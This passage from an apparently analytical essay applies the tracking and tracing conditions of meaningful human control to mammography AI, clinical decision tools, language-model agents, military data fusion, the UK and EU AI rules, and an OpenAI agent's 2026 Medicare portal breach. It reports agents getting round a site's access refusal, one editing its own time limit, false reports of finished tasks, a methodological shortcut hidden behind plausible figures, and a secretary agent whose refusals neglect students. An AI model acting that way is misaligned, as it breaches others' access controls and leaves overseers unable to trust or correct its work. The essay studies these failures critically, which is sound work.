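Pozzi and Santoni de Sio accept that a patient's own account may matter less in radiology, where the tool interprets an image. Breast cancer screening is therefore a simpler case. The Swedish MASAI trial used Transpara, a ScreenPoint Medical tool that gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, but in the trial a second radiologist read only those that scored 10. So the tool both advised radiologists and determined how much human attention each examination received.

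To meet the tracking condition, the radiologists and the tool together should recall a woman for further tests if she has cancer, and not if she doesn't. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and a newer version did so for 93.5%. But both versions gave that score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has failed to detect them. Under the trial's rule, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms for the other 55%, although some of those cancers may not have been visible at the time.

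The system also has to respond to reasons that are not in the image. Suppose a woman tells the staff that she has found a lump, and the tool gives her mammogram a score of 2. The tool can't take her report into account, so the staff must be able to send her for further tests whatever the score.

Understanding and responsibility could be divided as follows:

| Who | What they need to understand | What they are responsible for |
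|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Where the tool fails, and what each new version changes | Telling the screening programme about these limits |
| Screening programme | How well the tool works for its own patients and equipment | Choosing the rule for second readings, checking results and withdrawing the tool if necessary |
| Radiologist | That a low score does not rule out cancer, and what the tool tends to miss | Judging each examination |
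| Woman screened | What the AI does, and that a normal result can be wrong | Her own choices, such as whether to attend |

The doctor in charge of the programme is probably best placed to meet both parts of the tracing condition, because she can see the overall results and stop using the tool. A radiologist who reads one examination at a time may not notice that an update has changed the scores.

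The woman being screened may know the least about the AI's role. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, her examination is the same as before, because the AI is used only when the images are read. One member of the public quoted in *Cautious optimism* wanted to be able to opt in or out of medical AI at any time. A screening programme could respect this wish by telling women about the tool and offering two human readers to those who prefer them, though this would take up radiologists' time.

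### Whether clinicians can still disagree

The MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the AI tool or to standard double reading. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the tool and 1.76 with standard reading. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with the tool and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups (the specificity). Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the tool reduced the reading workload by 44%.

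Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" because there were 82 interval cancers with the tool and 93 without it. But the ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the tool would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it did. It covered one country and one screening round, and AJMC notes that less experienced radiologists might get different results. It also did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

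These results are good evidence that the radiologists and the tool together track cancer at least as well as two radiologists do. They don't show whether radiologists notice when the tool is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in an experiment that Sánchez describes. They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to standard diagnostic categories, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

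| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the researchers had made up the suggestions and included far more errors than real tools make, and no patient's health depended on the answers, so the effect could be much smaller in routine screening.

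A tool can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. In one study, ten British screening readers each read 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This study was small too, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

These findings are compatible with MASAI. Suppose 100 women have cancer and a tool flags 90 of them. With the tool, radiologists find 85 of those 90 and 4 of the other 10, or 89 in total. Without it, they find 70 of the 90 and 7 of the 10, or 77 in total. The tool prevents many missed diagnoses, but the 10 women it fails to flag are more likely to go undiagnosed. A programme that tracks only the total would not detect this harm.

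Clinicians may also reject advice that they should follow. In a randomised trial with 50 physicians, the median score on difficult written cases was 76% for those who could use GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions. Clinicians' disagreement contributes to control only if they are more likely to disagree when the tool is wrong.

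Clinicians also need their own skills to recognise an error, and a 2025 study from Poland suggests that these skills may decline after they start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI at four centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI detection tool. The endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648).

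The fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex. But they did not assign patients at random, so other differences between the two periods could explain it. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was the cause. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* presents a different colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring. AI tools can also improve detection while in use, and in a randomised trial of 685 patients, one raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A loss of skill would therefore matter most when the tool is unavailable or wrong.

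### What a clinician's signature shows

A clinician's signature on every decision doesn't prove that a hospital's diagnostic tools meet the tracing condition, because she may sign without understanding what the tools can do. The signature does show who made the decision, and she probably knows that others may blame her for it. A hospital that relies on the signature alone makes the same mistake as a ministry that only names an officer to answer for a weapon.

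Clinicians may be able to find out little about the reliability of the software they use, as the Epic Sepsis Model shows. Hundreds of US hospitals used this model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how reliable a model is across a whole population. Even a conscientious doctor who signed a treatment decision based on this model was not in a position to understand its limits.

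The tracing condition strictly requires only one person, who could be someone other than the treating physician, such as the hospital's head of patient safety. But Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that in medicine, tracing responsibility to just anyone, such as a lawmaker, is not enough. They want physicians themselves to have meaningful control because physicians have specific responsibilities to their patients.

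The hospital could reply that training, disclosure and monitoring would give physicians the understanding they lack when they sign. The evidence on training is not encouraging. In one trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model's advice. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice did not contain these errors. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it did not fully protect them from the bad advice.

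Disclosure would help more if it included specific weaknesses, such as a type of cancer the tool often misses. Patients need information too. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that before robotic surgery, patients may need to know what power the surgeon has to override the robot.

Monitoring seems the most promising of the three because it can detect problems that no single clinician could see. Sánchez proposes that hospitals study how often clinicians reject a tool's advice and how well they perform without the tool. A screening programme could also have radiologists record their judgment before they see the tool's output. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar arrangement in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, and examinations with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither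 radiologist had selected them. This protects the radiologists' first judgment from the tool's errors, but it loses most of MASAI's time savings.

With all three measures in place, a radiologist's signature could plausibly satisfy the tracing condition for a tool with a narrow task, as long as somebody repeats the checks after each update. The measures would not be enough for the doctor who uses NarxCare, because she may know the score is wrong and still follow it for fear of losing her licence. Sánchez reports that the ethicist Daniel Sokol recommends that clinicians record their reasons for accepting or rejecting a system's advice, and that "the system produced it" not count as a reason. This would help her only if regulators accepted a well-reasoned record as a defence for overriding the score.

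## Language-model agents that act on someone's behalf

Most current AI agents combine a language model, which turns an instruction into a plan, with software that lets the model search the web, run code or send email. An agent may take hundreds of steps between the instruction and the result, and often no person considers any of them. By contrast, a clinician who follows a tool's advice still makes one decision at a time and can record a reason for each.

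Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, distinguish delegating an action from delegating discretion. A driver who switches on cruise control delegates an action, but someone who asks an agent to look after her calendar also lets it decide how to do that. The agent has to interpret the instruction, set intermediate goals and carry them out, and it can go wrong at each stage. In 2024, for example, Sakana AI tested an agent meant to automate scientific research. When its experiments ran over the time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

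The tracking condition is harder to meet for a language-model agent than for a car. Engineers can build a speed limit into a car before anyone drives it, but an agent gets a short instruction and has to work out which of the reasons behind it matter. Tracing is also harder, because the person who gave the instruction may not know how the agent interpreted it.

### Sensible refusals that add up to neglect

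Baum and colleagues think the main danger is that small steps accumulate. The research-group leader's email agent, which they call a secretary agent, handles dozens of items an hour. It declines meetings because the slot is taken, the person is unfamiliar or the topic is minor. Students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already booked the time.

Suppose that 10 students and 20 other people ask for meetings in one week, and the agent declines every request for a slot that is already taken. It turns away 8 of the students and 2 of the others. Each refusal is correct on its own, but the agent has refused 80% of the students and only 10% of everyone else. It tracked a proximal reason each time, that the slot was taken, but failed to track a distal one, the leader's commitment to supervising her students. Similarly, it could forward an unpublished manuscript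 to six people, each time for a good reason, and circulate it far more widely than she would allow.

If she approved every message herself, the agent would save her little time, and she might still miss the pattern. A monthly summary might show it, but only after the students had gone without supervision. A human secretary would learn from colleagues that students matter, and the leader could ask whether he understood why. Baum and colleagues argue that neither works reliably with an agent, so the principal has to state her distal reasons before it starts. This shifts her effort from monitoring to planning, instructing and learning, all of which are part of Sheridan's supervisory control.

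### The normative agenda

The principal states these reasons in what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, a documented set of conditions under which the agent acts for her. The agenda has four kinds of content, shown here with invented examples.

| Content | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Keep the calendar workable, but put supervision before media requests |
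| Authorisation boundaries | Which actions, tools, data and contacts the agent may use | Do not forward unpublished work without permission |
| Considerations | The values and commitments that guide the agent where the rules run out | Students depend on her for supervision |
| Escalation triggers | When the agent must stop and ask | Ask her after declining three students in a week |

The agenda consists of reasons that have exceptions, not fixed rules. For instance, the agent may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but not if the journalist turns out to be a long-standing collaborator. New cases will keep producing exceptions, so nobody can write a complete agenda in advance, and two reasonable people could write different ones for the same job.

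The tracking condition also requires the agent's behaviour to change when the agenda changes. Developers can train the model to respond to the agenda (alignment), build limits into the agent, such as restrictions on its tools (internal containment), or put limits around it, such as a monitor that hands a task back to a person (external containment). If none of these works, the agenda states what the principal wanted but doesn't control what the agent does.

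The principal then writes the agenda, lets the agent run, and compares what it did with what she wanted. When she reads through a week of refusals, she may discover a commitment to her students that she had never thought to write down. She revises the agenda and starts again. Some reviews may happen within a single session, and others only when her job changes.

For this to work, the system must let the person it acts for give reasons as well as rules, keep records she can read, and apply her revisions promptly. Justifications that only a machine could read would not be enough, however many the system recorded.

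The cycle gives people regular chances to notice new reasons, which nobody had with the abandoned floodgate. But people learn partly from failures, so some students may miss their meetings before the leader sees the pattern. Baum and colleagues suggest trying out a draft agenda in simulations first. That should catch some problems, although the leader would have to think of including students who ask at short notice.

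### Who answers when the agent goes wrong

The link between the principal's reasons and the agent's behaviour can break at four points. Baum and colleagues call these bridging failures.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda is incomplete or unsuitable for the principal's role | The principal |
| Translation | The system cannot turn the agenda into a form the agent can use | The provider |
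| Compliance | The agent does not follow the agenda while it runs | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares the agent's work with the agenda | The principal if she was careless, or the provider if the system made the work unreadable |

It may be hard to tell these failures apart. If the agenda says that students matter and the agent still turns most of them away, the provider can blame vague wording and the principal can blame the agent. If they rerun the week with clearer wording and the refusals continue, the system is probably at fault. If the refusals stop, the parties may still disagree about whether a good agent should have understood the first version.

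The hardest case is one in which nobody is at fault. A confidential draft might leak through a kind of exchange nobody had seen before, even though the agenda was adequate and the principal inspected the agent's work carefully. Baum and colleagues apply Kiener's idea of strict moral answerability, according to which the principal must explain her reasons to the people affected even if she did nothing wrong. The word "strict" comes from law, where a strict offence requires no intention, recklessness or negligence.

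The principal can owe an answer without deserving blame. She may justify what happened, or excuse it by showing that she could not reasonably have known about the gap in her agenda. She may also reply that the harm fell outside her role or that the agent did not cause it. If she can give none of these replies, she can acknowledge the harm or apologise. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. The people affected may demand an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent reached its decision.

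The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable for what they did only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The principal had no chance to stop this particular leak, but she had an earlier chance to take precautions, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against leaks.

The reply is convincing for a duty to explain. A restaurant owner whose food makes a guest ill owes the guest an explanation, even if the kitchen was careful. Strict answerability resembles tracing a drunk driver's responsibility back to his decision to drink, except that the earlier decision need not have been wrong. But it can't replace the tracing condition, because a principal who has no idea what her agent can do would also owe an answer, even though she could explain very little. Baum and colleagues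 acknowledge that it also doesn't settle who pays compensation.

Baum and colleagues also hold that several parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity that they must divide. The principal and the provider might then each refer a student to the other for an answer. Baum and colleagues regard the order in which people should answer as a manageable governance problem.

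### Luck and the illusion of control

Suppose two group leaders write equally careful agendas, but only one of their agents meets a case that its agenda doesn't cover. Baum and colleagues admit that their account redistributes moral luck without removing it, but they argue that both leaders are answerable on the same terms and that luck affects only whether a leader's answer is a justification, an excuse or neither.

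That is a large concession, because people mind moral luck mostly for the difference between having a justification and being exposed to blame. In practice, nobody is likely to question the lucky leader. The other leader is protected only if the people judging her can set aside what they learned from the accident. A record of what she knew when she wrote the agenda would help them do that.

The second objection is that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. A company might produce them to satisfy a regulator without changing how its agents behave. Baum and colleagues reply that their requirements can't prevent this pretence but do make it easier to identify. For example, an agenda that includes reasons looks different from a form filled in to comply with a rule.

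This reply relies too much on how the documents look. A company could have a language model write a thoughtful agenda in a few minutes. Changing the agenda and then sending the agent a batch of test requests would give better evidence. If the leader tells the agent to put supervision first and it still refuses just as many students, the agenda isn't controlling the agent.

Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet their requirements. They cite a study by Shapira and colleagues that found eleven kinds of failure in agents during live testing, including false reports that a task was complete. They conclude that people should defer using high-risk agents if those agents need this form of oversight and current technology cannot support it.

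### Checking an agent's work in a biology laboratory

The fieldwork by Passi and Singh shows how much effort inspection can take. They observed biologists and computer scientists testing how well agents, including Claude Code and Codex, perform ordinary laboratory analyses. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Its figures were within the accepted range, and the team at first thought it had succeeded. When they examined its working, they found it had used one fly's data to represent the whole group. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The figures were within range because that fly happened to be close to the average.

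A test of tracking could expose this shortcut. Suppose five flies move at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimetres per second. Their mean speed is 10, the same as the third fly's. If the team changes the third fly's speed to 20, the mean rises to 12, but an agent that uses only that fly reports 20.

In another task, the agent had to label whether a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment. The lead researcher first checked on a graph that the left and right legs alternated, as they should when a fly walks. But the task used two programming languages, one that numbers video frames from 0 and one that numbers them from 1. An agent that overlooked this could shift every label by one frame, and the code would still run and the graph would still look plausible.

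These errors are a problem for the cycle that Baum and colleagues propose, because finding them required someone who knew how the analysis should work and looked beyond the result. A group leader can recognise that her students are being neglected, but a manager who delegates an analysis she could not do herself may not know what to look for.

The records may also be too long to read. In a study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Passi and Singh warn against relying on an agent's own explanation instead, since it may be incomplete or wrong. Baum and colleagues want the principal to review the agent's justifications along with its logs, so she would need to check those justifications against what the agent did.

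The laboratory team also disagreed about how much of the method to put in the instructions. Detailed instructions might "smuggle a solution" to the agent and spoil the test, while sparse ones left more of the method to the agent and made its wrong assumptions easier to see. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones. Someone who only wants the work done needn't worry about giving away the solution, but writing it out may take much of the effort the agent was supposed to save.

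Passi and Singh conclude that users cannot carry this burden alone. To intervene effectively, users need to know what the agent can do, see what it is doing and have some control over it. Developers therefore have to provide usable records and controls, and employers have to give overseers enough time, training and authority. Otherwise users may become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures that other people caused. Strict answerability could make this worse if people took the principal's duty to explain as a sign of guilt.

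The examples come from a single laboratory and do not show how often agents make such mistakes, but they are good evidence that a faulty method can go unnoticed when its result is correct.

### Agents in military targeting

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that some agents make human judgment ineffectual in war. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Davidovic is mainly concerned with data fusion, in which an agent would combine drone images, radar, intercepted messages and written reports into one picture for a commander.

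Such an agent would be useful because it takes initiative, interprets ambiguous information, sets its own intermediate goals and remembers earlier events. Davidovic argues that these same features displace human judgment. For example, an agent might remember that the shade of a tree once altered the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, and accept a less certain identification the next time without asking anyone. We can set out her argument in four steps:

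1. At a minimum, human judgment must be a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome of a strike.
2. Data fusion and intelligence analysis often determine why a military strikes one target and not another.
3. An agent that does this work takes over the initiative and interpretation on which the choice depends.
4. So human judgment is no longer a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome.

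Davidovic considers the reply that people exercise their judgment earlier, when they develop and test the agent. She thinks the agent reworks their intentions so much that those intentions can no longer explain what happens. Live supervision would not help either, because the agent processes too much data too quickly for a person to follow. Another AI system would have to supervise it, and that system would also have to interpret things.

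The step from 3 to 4 needs more support, because human judgment may still explain part of an outcome. If a commander forbids strikes near a hospital and the agent complies, her judgment helps explain why the hospital is still standing. Her order to attack also explains why there was a strike at all. But her judgment may not explain why a missile hit one truck and not the truck behind it, and the dead driver's family would want to know that. The argument is therefore stronger about the agent's choice between targets than about the limits humans set on that choice.

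Limits help only if the agent cannot reinterpret them. Davidovic points out that a language model may have to interpret even the explicit rules developers write about when to consult a human. A commander would be safer with limits outside the model, such as one that keeps a weapon within a fixed area.

The cycle of specification and inspection is much less useful here than for the secretary agent. A group leader who discovers the secretary agent's mistake on Friday can usually see the students the following week, but a commander who discovers a mistake after a month of strikes cannot help the people already killed. Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use these agents for data fusion and battle management in lethal contexts under current or foreseeable conditions, although she considers a ban unrealistic.

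Davidovic's case is partly a forecast. She takes Lattice, a battle-management system from the company Anduril, as her model, but knows of no public evidence that it relies on a language-model agent. The US Department of Defense announced plans in January 2026 to develop agents for battle management. Her paper is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed.

### The Medicare incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

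During an internal test, the agent was researching public spending on medicine. It ran without the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. When the portal refused it access to some information, it got around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the government considered the impact minor.

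The agent responded to its most proximal reason, a request for spending figures, and went to great lengths to find them. However, it did not respond to the reasons of the people who ran the portal and had chosen to keep some files private. It apparently also failed to track OpenAI's own distal reasons, since the company said its models "took actions we did not intend".

The refusal was a reason to stop, but the agent responded by looking for another way in. The driving model that overtook less often when its passenger was in a hurry similarly responded in the wrong direction.

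This was a specification failure if OpenAI had not told the agent to stop when a site refused access, and a compliance failure if it had. OpenAI would have to answer for it either way, because it was both the principal and the provider. But Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single human principal, so it does not identify who within the company should answer.

The documents that the government later released show who knew about the breach and when. The dates are in Australian time.

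| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
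| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

The tracing condition requires that somebody understood the agent well enough before it ran. People at OpenAI had chosen to run it without the usual safeguards, and they could probably have foreseen that it might try to get around a block, since Sakana's agent had tried to get around its own time limit two years earlier. Foreseeing this would have given them a reason to take precautions, such as restricting which sites the agent could reach. So there is a reasonable case for tracing responsibility to the people who set up the test, although it doesn't show that any of them understood the risk.

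Nobody at OpenAI detected the breach until August, so nobody could have stopped it while it was happening. OpenAI knew about the weakness by 12 August, but only Services Australia could take the portal offline, and it did so 34 days later. OpenAI had waited 29 of those days before sending the email.

In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before informing those affected, but should have told them much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have become known without the email. OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public. Early reports had mentioned Medicare and three other sites, where the agent appeared to have seen only public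 information.

Kwon's testimony is close to what strict answerability requires, because he gave reasons for the delay and acknowledged the failure. It doesn't show that OpenAI met the tracing condition in June, since a company can send someone to explain an incident even if nobody understood the risk at the time.

Information Age also reports that, shortly before Kwon testified, OpenAI said it was using its own models to help review about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. This supports Davidovic's expectation that people will need AI to oversee agents, at least at this scale.

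In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no existing law. The federal police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation does not clear the company.

The review recommended that companies report such incidents within a fixed time, which would let the people able to fix a weakness learn of it sooner. It also recommended a new offence of failing to prevent harm. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, this would apply to a company that did not take reasonable steps to prevent harm done by its model. A company that had taken those steps would not be guilty, but if we extend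 strict answerability to companies, it would still owe the people who ran the portal an explanation.

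## Use in vehicle ethics guidance and AI law

Australia's rapid review proposed an offence that would punish a company for not taking reasonable steps, and liability would not depend on a theory of control. Most laws on automated systems also don't rely on the theory. A legal or policy text can use the phrase "meaningful human control", adopt the tracking or tracing condition, or only include a similar requirement in its own words. These are easy to confuse because the phrase and the conditions can appear separately.

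### The 2020 report on automated vehicles

In 2019 a group of 14 independent experts began advising the European Commission on the ethics of driverless vehicles. Their report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), makes 20 non-binding recommendations to manufacturers, policymakers and researchers, and does not necessarily express the Commission's views. Filippo Santoni de Sio, but not Jeroen van den Hoven, was a member of the group, and he served as its rapporteur, as he notes in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2021).

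The last five recommendations each deal with one kind of responsibility:

- Obligation: the people and organisations involved should draw up a shared map of who has to do what.
- Virtue: companies should reward people who take responsibility, and driver training should prepare users for their new tasks.
- Accountability: someone must be able to explain what a vehicle did.
- Culpability: blame should be fair, which rules out both impunity and scapegoating.
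- Liability: victims should get compensation, if necessary without proof of fault.

The first four closely resemble the four kinds of responsibility that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguished in a paper the report cites as forthcoming.

The recommendation on culpability restates the tracing condition and cites the 2018 paper for it. It requires at least one person along the chain to have "sufficient power, knowledge, and expertise about the system" and to be sufficiently aware that others may react to them if something goes wrong. This version is stricter than the original because it requires power as well as understanding. It also seems to require such a person for every organisation involved, while the 2018 condition requires only one for the whole system. If one company builds a car and another trains its software, each would need someone who qualifies.

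Bonnefon and colleagues also conclude that companies and policymakers should not deploy technology that does not fit the abilities of the people available to run it, a point the 2018 paper left implicit. Their example of scapegoating is blaming a user for a crash caused by a split-second handover.

The report does not adopt the tracking condition in the same way. Its recommendation on traffic rules, which it calls "a means to road safety, not an end in themselves", comes closest. It recommends that policymakers consider when a car may break a rule, or hand over control so that a person can decide. This could help the bleeding passenger whose car kept to the speed limit under the two-rule algorithm. But the recommendation concerns one kind of reason, and the report sets no general requirement that a car's behaviour change as human reasons change.

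The report also recommends counterfactual explanations, which show what would have led a car to behave differently. Their main purpose in the report is to help people understand and contest what a car did, but engineers could also use them to test tracking. Tracing was probably easier than tracking to turn into guidance, because a company can appoint and train people without first deciding whose reasons its cars should follow.

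The report's summary of its recommendations does not use the phrase "meaningful human control", though the phrase appears in the titles of works cited in its notes. The report adopts one of the paper's two conditions, with changes, and recommends something similar to parts of the other.

### Who answers for a self-driving car in Britain

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles in advance much of what the Florida jury had to decide after the Key Largo crash, though it doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control" or adopt the tracking and tracing conditions. Under the Act, a car is self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. Level 2 cars, such as the Teslas in the Florida crashes, don't qualify, so their drivers keep a driver's full responsibilities.

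The Act creates two roles for a car that qualifies. The *authorised self-driving entity* is the company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for ensuring the car continues to drive safely and legally. The *user in charge* is a person in the car who could take control but is not driving.

| Matter | User in charge | Authorised company |
|---|---|---|
| How the car drives itself | Generally immune from prosecution | Must keep the car up to the legal standard, and faces penalties if it fails |
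| Handover | Must take over when the car's request expires | Must ensure the request comes in time, and that the car copes safely if nobody responds |
| Other duties | Must be fit to drive, and answers for matters such as insurance | Must give the regulator accurate safety information |

A car may also travel with no user in charge, in which case a licensed operator oversees the journey.

This division addresses Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's worry about manufacturers who pass responsibility to drivers. The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think an ordinary car drives itself. This should reduce the overconfidence that makes it hard for drivers to meet part (a) of the tracing condition.

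However, the Act mainly assigns responsibility to a company, while the tracing condition requires a responsible individual. The Act comes closer to meeting this condition where it provides for the company to nominate someone responsible for the safety information the company gives the regulator. This person would know that others could hold her to account for the information, but might have no say in how the car drives.

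The Act requires safety principles for the car's behaviour that aim for it to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard covers part of the purpose of tracking, since careful drivers slow down near schools. But a regulator could apply it by comparing average crash rates, and a car that always fails to detect wheelchair users could still have a low average.

The scheme needs detailed regulations before companies can use it. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, and to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services from spring 2026.

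United Nations vehicle rules address some of the same issues. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, normally gives a driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins an emergency stop on its own. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now permits, the car travels about 360 metres in that time. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, requires level 2 systems to detect when a driver has disengaged and to warn them, which addresses the kind of prolonged inattention that preceded the 2016 crash. The UN forum that writes these rules set June 2026 as its target for adopting a broader regulation on automated driving, which would require manufacturers to make a case for their system's safety and report on its performance in use. All these rules require things that would help a car meet the tracking and tracing conditions, but none requires an assessment of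 whether it meets them.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It applies to providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, while Article 26 applies to deployers, who use it. The hiring tool from Cavalcante Siebert's paper would normally be a high-risk system, with its supplier as the provider and the employer as the deployer. Neither article applies directly to most cars, because the Act leaves them to EU vehicle law, which must take the Act's requirements into account. The Act also excludes systems exclusively for military use.

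Neither article applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The table compares the main clauses with the two conditions.

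| Clause | What it requires | Nearest part of the account |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Tracking, through the overseer |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Tracking: it names some reasons that count |
| 14(3) | Measures suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context | The threshold for either condition |
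| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Tracing, part (a) |
| 14(4)(b) | They can remain aware of automation bias | Tracing, part (a), extended to their own weaknesses |
| 14(4)(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | Tracing, part (a) |
| 14(4)(d) and (e) | They can reject or reverse an output, and stop the system | Tracking, through the overseer |
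| 14(5) | Two people normally verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | None: it fixes the number of people in the loop |
| 26(1) | The deployer follows the provider's instructions | Weakly tracking: it passes on the provider's limits |
| 26(2) | Overseers have competence, training, authority and support | Tracing, part (a), and the power to act |
| 26(4) | Input data under the deployer's control suit the system's purpose | Tracking the facts |
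| 26(5) | The deployer monitors the system, reports risks and suspends use if necessary | Tracking over time |
| 26(6) | The deployer keeps logs for at least six months | Backward links from an outcome to people's decisions |
| 26(7) and (11) | The deployer informs workers, and people affected by certain decisions | None directly: it helps them ask for an explanation |

The best match is between Article 14(4)(a) and part (a) of the tracing condition, since both concern what a system can do and neither requires knowledge of its inner workings. Articles 14(4) and 26(2) also fit Flemisch's rule that authority should not exceed ability, because Article 26(2) gives the overseer authority and Article 14(4) requires a system that lets her use that authority. Like the 2020 report, the Act also requires the power to act, which the 2018 account does not.

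Part (b) of the tracing condition has no counterpart in the two articles. A recruiter could complete her training, know the tool's error rates and have full authority to overrule it, but still believe that any unfair rejection is the supplier's problem. Neither article requires her to understand that rejected applicants may rightly blame her. A trainer could easily add this, although an employer might not want staff to consider who is to blame.

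The articles also don't require the system itself to respond well when nobody intervenes. Article 14 ensures that a person can correct a bad output, so a tool could satisfy it while producing many bad outputs. Other articles, on risk management and accuracy, partly address this, but an accurate tool could still rely on an irrelevant feature, as the snow classifier did.

Article 14(4)(d) lets a manager reject any name on the hiring tool's list, but this does not help a good applicant whom the tool left off. Whether this oversight is "effective", as Article 14(1) requires, would depend on whether a regulator or court considers only the list or everyone who applied. The tracking-and-tracing account clearly requires considering everyone who applied, because it counts every decision the tool makes as part of the system.

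### Whether limits set in advance count as oversight

The words "while it is in use" seem to exclude control that people exercise beforehand. This would make AI agents difficult to oversee, since nobody can review every step they take. Baum and colleagues argue that the normative agenda, the documented purposes and limits a principal gives her agent, can count as oversight under Article 14.

Writing the agenda, running the agent and inspecting the result all happen after the provider releases the system, so on this reading the principal is overseeing the system in use even when she is writing instructions.

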